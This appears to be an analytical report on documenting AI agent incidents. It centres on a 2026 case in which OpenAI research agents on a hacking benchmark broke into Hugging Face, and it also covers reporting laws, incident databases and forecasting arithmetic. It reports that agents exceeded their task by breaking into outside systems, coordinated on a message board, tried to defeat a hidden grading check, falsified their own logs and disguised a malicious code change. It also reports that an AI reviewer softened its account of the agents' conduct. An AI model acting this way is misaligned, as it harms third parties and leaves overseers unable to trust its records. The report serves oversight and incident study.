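The OpenAI and METR reports of 26 August agree on many details. OpenAI dates the first leak of internal Hugging Face data to 04:38 UTC on 11 July and the first command on the company's machines to 16:07. METR gives about 04:40 and 16:00. This agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent accounts would provide, because both reports rest largely on OpenAI's records and OpenAI drew partly on METR's findings. The reports also differ on some simple facts, such as the number of valid credentials in the batch that an agent found on 10 July. OpenAI counts 14, while METR mentions two.

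A more important disagreement is about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says, as it and Hugging Face did in July, that they were looking for solutions to copy. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. METR's explanation fits the order of events better. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, so they had little need to copy solutions. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got their answers, and they were trying to get past that check, which OpenAI had never implemented.

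If METR is right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have prevented the attack. A forecaster should expect similar incidents wherever agents are given hard tasks and believe that a hidden check will reject their work.

Some agents also falsified small parts of their own records. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it had, and every case it found was an obvious small test. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if OpenAI keeps separate logs for its monitors or did not observe the cases METR found, but neither organisation says which is the case.

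OpenAI's report has one result that is especially useful for forecasting a recurrence. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up than a solved one:

(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47 times

Impossible tasks probably explain only part of this behaviour. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and agents with unsolvable tasks had reason to work longer. Even so, a forecaster should expect much less of this behaviour from agents whose tasks are feasible.

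### How the outside team worked

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They had agreed on seven questions with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how their reasoning developed, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym contributed.

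The evidence arrived in instalments:

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Share of agents' activity covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A little over 90% |

The 1.2 million entries represent just over 70,000 messages and files because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. Reporting "1.2 million messages" would have overstated the traffic about 17-fold.

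The team measured how much it was missing by drawing random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the moment an agent wrote each one. On the second visit, it could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later traced 6 of those 15, and about 25% of a larger sample of 300. After the third delivery, the team traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and six more to a likely author. METR concludes that the agents in its dataset wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. The sample alone barely supports this, since attributing 99 of 100 messages gives a 95% interval of about 95% to 99.8%.

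Any investigator with two separate records of the same events can use this test. The freight company could pick 100 ledger changes at random from its accounting software and look for each one in the invoice agent's transcripts. If it found only 30, it would know that most of the agent's work was missing from the transcripts.

The third delivery changed the findings as well as the coverage. The team learned only then that agents had succeeded in falsifying records, so a report published after the second visit would have missed this.

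The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents without benefiting from it. The model flagged passages, rated their importance from 1 to 5 and explained each rating. Other copies of the model summarised the results, and the investigators read selected passages themselves. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

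### Weaknesses in the evidence

The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions. The team estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock, and tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst error was about nine hours. Because the known times cluster together, the test provides little evidence of how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without a known time.

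An error that large could change a forecast. The agents took about 11.5 hours to get from the first leak of Hugging Face's data to running commands on its machines. If one of those two times were wrong by nine hours, the actual gap could be as short as 2.5 hours or as long as 20.5. A company deciding how fast its security staff must respond would plan very differently for those two figures.

Most of the transcripts are also missing a little of the agent's activity. Some stop early, and METR estimates that restarts of the agents' computers erased the record of 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of the server to alter the board. METR considers it unlikely that they made important changes but can't rule it out.

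A developer can reduce such doubts by copying the logs to a place the agents can't reach as soon as it discovers an incident. It should also publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Outsiders can then confirm that the file they receive weeks later matches the one the developer originally copied, although a hash can't reveal changes made before the copy.

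The model is also part of the record. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the attack, so neither the outside team nor OpenAI's researchers could run it. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out replay with the model behind 95% of the agents. A report should mention whether the developer has kept the model and who may use it.

Three people could not have read all this material. Many transcripts run to millions of tokens. If the average were 3 million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours for one transcript and almost a century of full-time work for all 1,300. The team therefore left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

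METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and a second copy of the model suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators noticed no outright lies but aren't confident they would have noticed any.

Results that depend on the model's judgement are therefore less certain than simple counts. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their records, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%. The figure of 700 attackers also depends on how "attacker" is defined, because it includes agents that only helped prepare the attack, for example by looking for exposed credentials. The team could have tested such figures by having another developer's model label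 a few hundred of the same passages, then reading the ones the two models labelled differently.

Hugging Face relied on AI for its analysis too. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2. METR's team ran into similar filters until OpenAI switched them off. Investigators should arrange access in advance to a capable model that will process such material.

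OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It withheld the agents' budgets and some details of how it had trained and used the research model. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR states that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

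The redactions affect forecasts more than they affect METR's conclusions. Without the budgets, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate what the attack cost. METR says only that tens of thousands of agents were launched. If there were 20,000, 6% of them joined the board, but if there were 90,000, only 1.3% did.

OpenAI also set the dates of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data coming from 7 July onwards. OpenAI says agents were already leaving messages for one another during training in May. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator control of OpenAI's server. That model belongs to the same family as Astra, though OpenAI had trained it differently. Both events fell outside those dates, so someone who read only METR's findings might attribute the whole incident to a single unusual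 model during a single week.

### The dispute over the terms

Critics argue that the team was too small and the terms too narrow. The agreed questions did not include where the behaviour came from or whether it was part of a broader pattern, and the investigators saw almost nothing from the period when the agents began to collaborate. One critic thinks METR should have withdrawn when it discovered this, or at least made the omission far more prominent. Another objects to calling the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and will decide whether to invite the same people next time.

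METR's investigators concede that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. But they stand by their conclusions, replying that OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They also defend their use of AI, saying they could not have done a similar investigation by hand in the time they had.

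The critics are right about the scope, but METR's report does not favour OpenAI. It gives the number of agents, which OpenAI's report omits, contradicts OpenAI's account of the motive, and describes falsified records. If METR had refused the terms, the public would have had only the companies' versions. A forecaster can rely on METR for most of what happened between 8 and 13 July, but OpenAI is still the main source for how the behaviour arose and how often it occurs. OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike check key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI and its lawyers.

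### What an investigation should answer

METR published its own list of questions on 28 July, the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. Six of the seven agreed questions closely match items on that list, but the agreement left out three others. The table lists all nine, with the access an investigator would need to answer each.

| Question | Access needed | Result in the Hugging Face case |
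|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and were they in general use or only for testing? | Launch records for every run | Answered, partly on OpenAI's word |
| What instructions did they have? | Full prompts and settings | Answered in outline |
| What did they do, and in what order? | Complete transcripts with times | Mostly answered, with estimated times |
| How did their reasoning develop? | The models' unedited written reasoning | Answered, mainly from passages an AI selected |
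| Did they hide their actions? | Logs that the agents could not alter | Partly answered |
| Did they collaborate? | Messages matched to their authors | Answered |
| Was this part of a broader pattern? | Runs from before and after the incident | Excluded |
| Would they do something worse in other circumstances? | The model, to run under new conditions | Excluded; nobody could run the model |
| How did training produce the behaviour, and what would correct it? | Training records and earlier versions of the model | Excluded |

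Forecasts of a recurrence depend most on the three excluded questions, which OpenAI partly answers. It reports that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that models became over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions it uses in its products. The experiments behind the second finding were preliminary, which limits how reassuring it is. OpenAI also attributes that finding to ChatGPT's set-up in one passage and to that of Codex, its coding agent, in another. Outsiders with access to the models could repeat the test and determine which set-up produced the result.

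### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside team that has to negotiate access after an incident loses time. METR reached its agreement 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and received nearly complete data 17 days after that. Both companies have since made standing arrangements.

In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

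OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Evaluators already inside OpenAI in June might have questioned the decision to let the ExploitGym run continue. They could at least have asked for copies of the early messages while staff were rebuilding the server. But evaluators can examine only what their access agreement covers. If OpenAI's assessors may examine a finished model but not its training runs, they could still miss agents learning to leave one another messages, as happened in May.

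### Fields for the record

A retrospective should describe its own evidence as carefully as it describes the incident. For METR's investigation, the entries would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sources held | About 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning; a copy of the main message board; conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Gaps | Just under 10% of activity on the board; only one transcript from before 7 July; no access to the main model |
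| Record integrity | Small falsifications in at least 96 transcripts; board copied after agents could have altered it |
| Redactions and their effect | Budgets and training details withheld, so readers can't estimate the cost of a repeat or fully explain the behaviour |
| Who checked | Three outsiders over six days, mostly through GPT-5.6 Sol; OpenAI commented on drafts |
| Version history | First draft 1 August; major revisions 7 and 19 August, after new data; published 26 August |

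The version history should list which claims changed, when, and why. OpenAI put dated updates at the top of its July page, which is good practice, but left "pre-release" in the text below. A forecaster who had saved that phrase on 21 July would have had to reread the whole page to discover that it was misleading. METR is more explicit about one of its own corrections. It first thought that a word that kept appearing on the message board referred to a stage of a project, and learned on its third visit that the word was part of an agent's name.

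Each claim should have its own confidence label, because one report can contain both a well-documented count and a guess about motives. The labels also need definitions. Here "high" means at least 90% likely to be true, "medium" 60 to 90%, and "low" under 60%.

| Claim, as of 26 August 2026 | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without instructions to do so | High | The victim, the developer and the outside team agree |
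| About 1,200 agents used the main message board | High | Messages and transcripts match, and the team tested for gaps |
| About 700 joined the attack | Medium | An AI did the labelling, using a broad definition |
| They mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked | Medium | It fits the order of events, but OpenAI gives a different motive |
| No agent had erased its past records by 13 July | Medium | The team found no success, but a successful erasure might leave no trace |
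| OpenAI's product set-up makes such break-ins over 100 times less likely | Low | Only the developer has tested it, in preliminary experiments |

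## Reporting forms, laws and what to make public

Few incidents receive an investigation like METR's. For most, the only structured record is a form or database entry designed to track harm, so it omits much of what a forecaster needs.

### What the existing forms record

The AI Incident Database compiles its entries from published sources and does not investigate the events. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to name the system, its developer, whoever used it and whoever was harmed, and to describe the event in about 500 characters. There is no separate field for the model's version, though the guide warns that a product can change substantially while keeping its name.

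CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, added a more detailed taxonomy of harm to the database, including a field for autonomy. Between June 2022 and June 2024, it applied the taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents, and then stopped. AISI's July 2026 exercise is Incident 1633 in the database, so the autonomy field covers fewer than one in five entries and hardly any that involve current agents.

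The OECD's common framework also has an autonomy field, but it isn't interchangeable with CSET's. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, CSET's level 1 is a system that works with nobody watching, and level 3 is one that only makes suggestions to a person. The OECD's four levels run the other way, from no autonomy to high autonomy. CSET also records the autonomy at the time of the incident, while the OECD records the system's maximum. The agent that robbed the invented insurer would probably get the OECD's highest level, because it surveyed the network unattended for seven hours. A CSET annotator who looked at the break-in, which a person had to approve, might choose the least autonomous level.

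CSET's taxonomy also includes questions about whether the incident happened in a test, who ran the test, and whether conditions were controlled or close to real use. The answers would help separate what an AI system can do from what its surroundings allowed. But Anthropic's four 2026 incidents happened in tests that were meant to be controlled and weren't, because of a configuration error. A form therefore needs to record both the intended and actual conditions.

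*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes how the OECD developed its reporting form. The OECD collected 88 criteria from four existing sources, including a product recall portal, then kept the 10 that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 others. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The system's name and version are optional, so someone could complete every mandatory field without identifying the model.

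Two research proposals come closer to what a forecaster needs. Ezell and colleagues divide the information between the report and fuller records that developers keep for investigators. The template by Sidhu and colleagues requires reporters to give the model's version and to mark dates and quantities as known, estimated or unknown. It also links first, follow-up and final reports through a shared number.

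The table compares these forms with AIAAIC, an independent public repository of AI incidents and controversies.

| Field | AI Incident Database | CSET taxonomy | AIAAIC | OECD | Ezell and colleagues | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name only | No | No | Optional | Exact version | Mandatory |
| Scaffold | Type of system only | No | No | No | Tools in the report; code and logs on request | Optional |
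| Safeguards | No | No | No | Only steps taken afterwards | On request | Optional |
| Autonomy | Only a label for agents | Three levels | No | Four levels, optional | No field, but logs would show it | Optional, in free text |
| Novelty | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Denominator | No | No | No | Only breadth of deployment | No | No |
| Evidence quality | Sources attached, cautious wording | Two annotators per incident | Public sources | Supporting material mandatory | Redacted logs; full logs on request | Known, estimated or unknown |

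None of the six has a field for a denominator or novelty. Two more questions would fill most of the gap: "How many similar runs took place in the same period?" and "Which earlier systems did you check before calling this new?" A developer could usually answer these, but a victim or a journalist usually can't, so the form should allow "unknown".

Combining the existing databases wouldn't supply the missing facts, and it would be difficult. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, note that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC differ in structure and level of detail.

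The rules for inclusion also affect what a forecaster can learn. In the AI Incident Database, an event usually doesn't count even as near harm if a system's built-in safeguard stopped it. Suppose agents attempt 100 harmful actions in one year and safeguards stop half, leaving 50 to record. The next year the agents make 200 attempts and safeguards stop 95%, leaving 10. The database would show an 80% fall although attempts had doubled. Harm would have fallen, but a forecaster would be wrong to conclude that the models were weaker or better behaved.

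Atherton and McGregor warn against using their counts as safety rates. A campaign and the individual attacks within it can all have separate entries, and merging two names for the same company can change its total without any new incident.

### What the law requires

Reporting laws could supply facts that no public database has, because they apply to the companies that hold the logs. So far these laws mostly cover serious harm, and the reports go to officials.

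The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. It doesn't require them to report near misses. Providers report to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as 2 days for the infrastructure cases, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise.

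Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the European Commission's AI Office instead. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. Ezell and colleagues quote its third draft, which called for reports to include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including the outputs that led to the incident. The final code of July 2025 adds a 5-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, requires a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and calls for any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. Those patterns make it the most useful of these regimes for forecasting, at least for the officials who read the reports.

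California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report need only include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary, but only of anonymised, aggregated information. A forecaster may therefore learn, for example, that California received six reports, but not which models were involved or how many runs the reports came from.

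New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the final version adopts California's definition. The agreed changes that the governor's office announced in December 2025 gave companies 72 hours to report incidents and placed the new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

California's definition would probably miss several of the incidents forecasters have learned the most from. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and nothing published about the Hugging Face attack suggests any of these. The fourth covers models that deceive their own developer. The agents' falsified records might fall under it, but a company in that position would have to decide for itself. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer,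 not its developer, so the fourth category would not seem to apply. GTG-1002's use of Claude for espionage wouldn't qualify either unless it had led to far greater harm.

This threshold is reasonable for an emergency office, which has to act on the reports it receives, but it's too high for forecasting, because evidence that a model can do something dangerous usually appears before anyone dies as a result.

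Short deadlines also mean that the first report will be incomplete. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack, so a 15-day report would have been due on 4 August, before the outside investigators had most of the transcripts. The EU code deals with this by requiring updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident. California lets developers amend their reports but doesn't require them to.

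### METR's 44 incidents

METR published *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in May 2026 and designed it for comparing incidents. It contains 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and scores each one on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a restricted environment or using resources it wasn't meant to have. Deception is what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives lying to users and discouraging them from investigating as examples.

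Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is for agents that stayed within the bounds of the task, and the highest is for those that resisted an active human investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier. It scores overreach by how hard the same thing would have been for a person to do, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

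This uses the same scales to rate a system that cheated on a test and one that broke into a server, regardless of who wrote the original account. A forecaster can also turn the tiers into a checkable question, such as "Will METR place any incident from 2027 in the highest tier for deception?" One good example is enough to answer it, so the collection doesn't have to be representative.

In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, its deception could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent had taken effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from the logs, but the Hugging Face attack came close to doing so two months later.

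The collection can't support a rate or a comparison between companies, because of how METR assembled it:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's published model reports | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

After a quick, informal review, METR picked its own 18 incidents as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Anthropic's 21 incidents make up almost half the total, largely because Anthropic publishes long reports about its models. Thirteen of them involve the newer Mythos Preview and one involves Opus 4.6, but these counts don't measure how often each model misbehaves. METR says that the public accounts often contain very little information and that it can't rule out that companies missed or didn't disclose much more severe incidents.

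Another weakness is that Opus 4.7 did the grading and was itself involved in seven of the incidents. Grading them again with a model from another developer would show whether this affected the scores. Neither scale accounts for how many attempts or tokens an agent needed.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by contrast, reports severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of the sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of coding-agent work, and severe overselling of results in 1.8%. A company whose use resembled those sessions could expect severe evasion in about 190 of every 10,000 sessions. Each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, so the figures don't reliably show which model behaves best. Scoring a random sample of such sessions on METR's scales would give both a rate and a measure of severity. If every model also worked on the same tasks, forecasters could compare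 the models.

### Reasons to withhold, and reasons to mislead

Companies have four good reasons to keep parts of an incident private, but withholding some parts hurts forecasts much more than withholding others. Publishing an attack method could help someone repeat the attack, but a forecaster mostly needs to know how hard it was to carry out. The victim's name matters even less to a forecaster. The AI Incident Database often records a group such as "elderly scam victims" instead of a name, and "a mid-sized insurer with round-the-clock security staff" would be more useful to a forecaster than the insurer's name.

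Trade secrets pose the hardest tradeoff. Competitors most want to know about budgets, special training and scaffold design, but forecasters need those details to judge how soon someone else could do the same.

Liability affects whether a record exists. Ezell and colleagues note that unclear law on sharing incident data discourages full documentation, and that privacy rules and confidentiality agreements can prevent a company from keeping some logs. In 2025 Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some business customers could arrange for it to store nothing. Anthropic was able to find its January 2026 incident seven months later because it still had the transcripts of its own tests. Under the 30-day default, the logs of an undetected incident in customer traffic would have been deleted six months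 before that.

Most writers also benefit from making the AI look either more or less capable. A developer selling a model for security work gains if readers think it is formidable but loses if a regulator does, so it may describe the same incident differently to different audiences. A victim has a reason to call an attack highly sophisticated, because being breached by an unprecedentedly capable AI is less embarrassing than having left a weak password in place. Security companies gain from alarm, and so may evaluators who depend on donations.

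If the law requires a company to report that a model deceived its developer but not that a model was confused, the company has a reason to conclude that its model was confused. Anthropic first gave a milder explanation of its 2026 incidents and later rejected it on better evidence, so a regulator shouldn't treat a company's first classification as final.

Openness can also make a company look worse than its competitors. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic. Ranking developers by that count would favor those that published nothing. Requiring every developer to search a fixed number of runs and report the results, even if it found nothing, would remove much of this disadvantage.

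A forecaster can partly correct for these incentives by giving more weight to statements that go against the writer's interests. Anthropic's admission that Claude made up passwords during the GTG-1002 campaign is more credible than its estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

### Substitutes for the full details

**Difficulty classes.** A report can give broad classes for novelty and the expert time required without describing the method, but forecasters won't know where in a class the incident falls. Suppose the length of task AI agents can complete doubles every four months, and a report describes the hardest step as "one to eight weeks of expert work". Eight weeks is three doublings from one week, so the incident's place on the trend is uncertain by a year. "Two to four weeks" would reduce that to four months. Readers can't check a claim of novelty without knowing what the agent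 did, so someone with access to the details should confirm the class.

A narrow range for the computing budget is nearly as useful as the exact figure for judging one incident, but a broad range can hide a trend. If reports a year apart both put the cost of an attack at "$100 to $1,000", the real cost could have fallen almost tenfold in between. Developers could agree on the ranges in advance, with each upper limit twice the lower limit. This would also stop a writer from choosing a range that makes the figure look small.

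Delaying publication until the victim has fixed its systems does little harm to forecasts if the delay is a few weeks. After six months, anyone might be able to download a comparable model, given the short lag that AISI found between closed and open-weight models. A developer should therefore immediately publish the model's name, the budget range, the difficulty class and a hash of the withheld text, and hold back only the method.

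**A developer can give a fuller version of a retrospective to a few readers.** Anthropic did this with its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, giving METR an unredacted copy. METR's public review (2026) covers both Anthropic's argument and its redactions. METR judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. That report was a risk assessment, but the same arrangement would work for an incident retrospective.

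With this last substitute, forecasters can't use the evidence to answer new questions, such as what the Hugging Face attack cost. An evaluator could partly make up for this by answering a few fixed questions about the hidden material, such as whether the successful run cost more than $1,000. The evaluator should also state whether the redactions make the AI look more capable, less capable or neither. A regulator's private copy helps forecasters only if the regulator publishes something comparable.

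The versions for the theft from the insurer might look like this. The whole case is invented, including the costs, dates and details of the insurer.

| Item | Public, within two weeks | Public, after repairs | Regulators and named evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Insurer with about 2,000 staff | The same | Name and contact details |
| Model | Name and exact version | The same | Account records |
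| Method | Known weakness, public method | Type of weakness and the repair | Full logs |
| Hardest step | 8 to 16 hours of expert work | The same | The expert's notes |
| Computing cost | $100 to $200 | $140 | Itemised bill |
| Human work | 6 hours and five decisions, plus 80 hours of set-up | What each decision involved | Messages between operators and agent |

The first column alone would support most forecasts. The main thing missing is whether another gang could copy the operation, which depends partly on the scaffold. An evaluator could answer that question without publishing the code.

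### Near misses and the aviation model

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

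The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report incidents to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, agrees not to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the person filed a report within ten days. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

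AI has nothing similar. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats the anonymity of reporters as one of seven basic design choices, along with choices such as who receives the reports and what happens afterwards. Its nine case studies from safety-critical industries include systems run by regulators and systems run by agencies that don't regulate. That difference matters a great deal to people deciding whether to report their own mistakes.

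The comparison with aviation is weakest on anonymity, at least for the leading developers. Thousands of crews fly the same aircraft into the same airports, so removing the airline and the date from a report leaves many possible sources. METR's collection includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously, but only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access for that assessment, so a random guess would have at least a one-in-four chance of naming the right company. Removing the name would not hide the company behind a more distinctive event, because a description such as "Hundreds of agents left a hacking test and broke into a company that hosts AI models" could fit only one incident.

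A trusted organisation could pool developers' reports and publish a pattern only after, say, three developers had described it. This would protect developers better, but it would delay or suppress the reports forecasters most need, those of new behaviours, because at first only one developer will have seen them.

Aviation's promise of immunity is also hard to apply to AI. It protects individuals who made a mistake. The equivalent in AI would be the engineer who left a connection open, who could be easy to identify if only a few people worked on that test. Sidhu and colleagues examined the public safety policies of 11 developers and found that four explicitly described channels for escalation or whistleblowing, though the others may have them internally. Extending immunity to the company would be a much larger concession, since it could shield a developer that had knowingly taken a risk.

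This approach works much better for the businesses that use AI agents. Thousands of companies might have an invoice agent that found a payroll password, so a report could leave out the freight company's name and still include the model, its version and the instructions it had. A forecaster with twenty such reports about one model, each from a different company, would know that the behaviour wasn't a quirk of one company's set-up. The developer would still be identifiable, and might argue that its customers had configured the agent badly. It should be able to reply to a report but not block its publication.

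Even a successful confidential reporting system for AI wouldn't produce incident rates by itself. NASA's doesn't either, although aviation has good public figures for the number of flights. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many runs their agents make, so the system would also need monthly totals of runs from developers, broken down by model and by whether the agent had internet access.

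## Updating a forecast from an incident report

A forecaster with a good incident report still has to decide how far to move a probability. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update once the forecaster has estimated how likely such a report would be if the forecast event is going to happen, and how likely it would be if it isn't.

The rule is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 30% is odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Then

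new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.

### One incident, two versions of the report

In an invented example, a forecaster estimates the probability that, by the end of 2027, a model that anyone can download will take over a specified simulated company network in at least half of its attempts, with no human help after the start. The forecaster's prior, the probability before seeing new evidence, is 30%. A company then announces that criminals broke into its network with an AI agent built on a downloadable model.

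The announcement gives few details and leaves out how much of the work the criminals did themselves. The forecaster thinks such an announcement had a 0.60 chance of appearing if the answer will be yes and a 0.45 chance if it will be no. The two numbers are close because criminals can complete a break-in with a weak model by doing the difficult parts themselves. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.45, or 1.33, so the forecast rises only to 36%.

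A full report would list the human decision points, which divides the thin report's probability between two cases:

| What the forecaster reads | Probability if yes | Probability if no | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin report | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.33 | 36% |
| Full report, little human steering | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | 68% |
| Full report, heavy human steering | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 11% |

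For little steering, the calculation is

0.30/0.70 × 0.50/0.10 = 2.14, and 2.14/3.14 = 68%

If the criminals steered the model heavily, the forecast falls below the original 30%, even though the break-in succeeded. They probably wouldn't have had to help so much if downloadable models were close to carrying out such a break-in alone.

Someone who has read only the thin report can work out how likely each version of the full one is. The overall probability of a report showing little steering is 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.22, and for heavy steering it is 0.275. Given that one of them is true, the chances are 44% and 56%, and

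0.44 × 68% + 0.56 × 11% = 36%

The average of the two possible forecasts, 68% and 11%, weighted by how likely each answer to the steering field is, has to equal the thin report's 36%. If it were higher, the forecaster would already expect to raise the forecast and should do so immediately. The steering field is valuable because its two possible answers lead to very different forecasts. A hospital that would replace its security system if the probability passed 50% would do nothing at 36%. With the full report, it would replace the system if the forecast were 68% and keep it if the forecast were 11%.

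The full report also improves the expected Brier score, from 0.23 with the thin report to 0.15. The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy that squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Adding the victim's name would barely improve the score, because the forecast would be about the same whatever the name was.

### Errors in the inputs

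Nobody can look up these likelihoods, so a forecaster should try other plausible values. If the probability of a report showing little steering were 0.20 rather than 0.10 when the answer is no, the report would raise the forecast to 52% instead of 68%.

The report may also be wrong. Suppose investigators mistake heavy steering for light one time in five, perhaps because the criminals discussed their decisions somewhere the logs don't cover. A report of little steering then has a probability of 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.52 if the answer is yes and 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.17 if it is no. The likelihood ratio falls from 5 to about 3, and the forecast from 68% to 57%. A good evidence section, with complete logs and an outside check, could therefore raise the forecast by up to 11 percentage points here, even if the reported facts of the attack stayed the same.

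### More reports do not always mean more incidents

By the following year the forecaster may have dozens of reports of break-ins with downloadable models, and may want to infer a trend. The number of published reports is a product:

reports = attempts × success rate × share detected × share published

A rise in any of the four produces more reports. In this invented example, everything but the success rate goes up:

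| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1 million | 4 million |
| Successful break-ins | 100 | 200 |
| Share detected | 20% | 40% |
| Share of detected cases published | 50% | 75% |
| Published reports | 10 | 60 |
| Reports per million attempts | 10 | 15 |
| Break-ins per million attempts | 100 | 50 |

The number of reports rose sixfold, but the number of reports per attempt rose only 50%. After also correcting for changes in detection and publication, the rate per attempt fell by half. Less skilled criminals may have started using the models, or companies may have improved their defences, so this fall doesn't prove that the models got worse at hacking.

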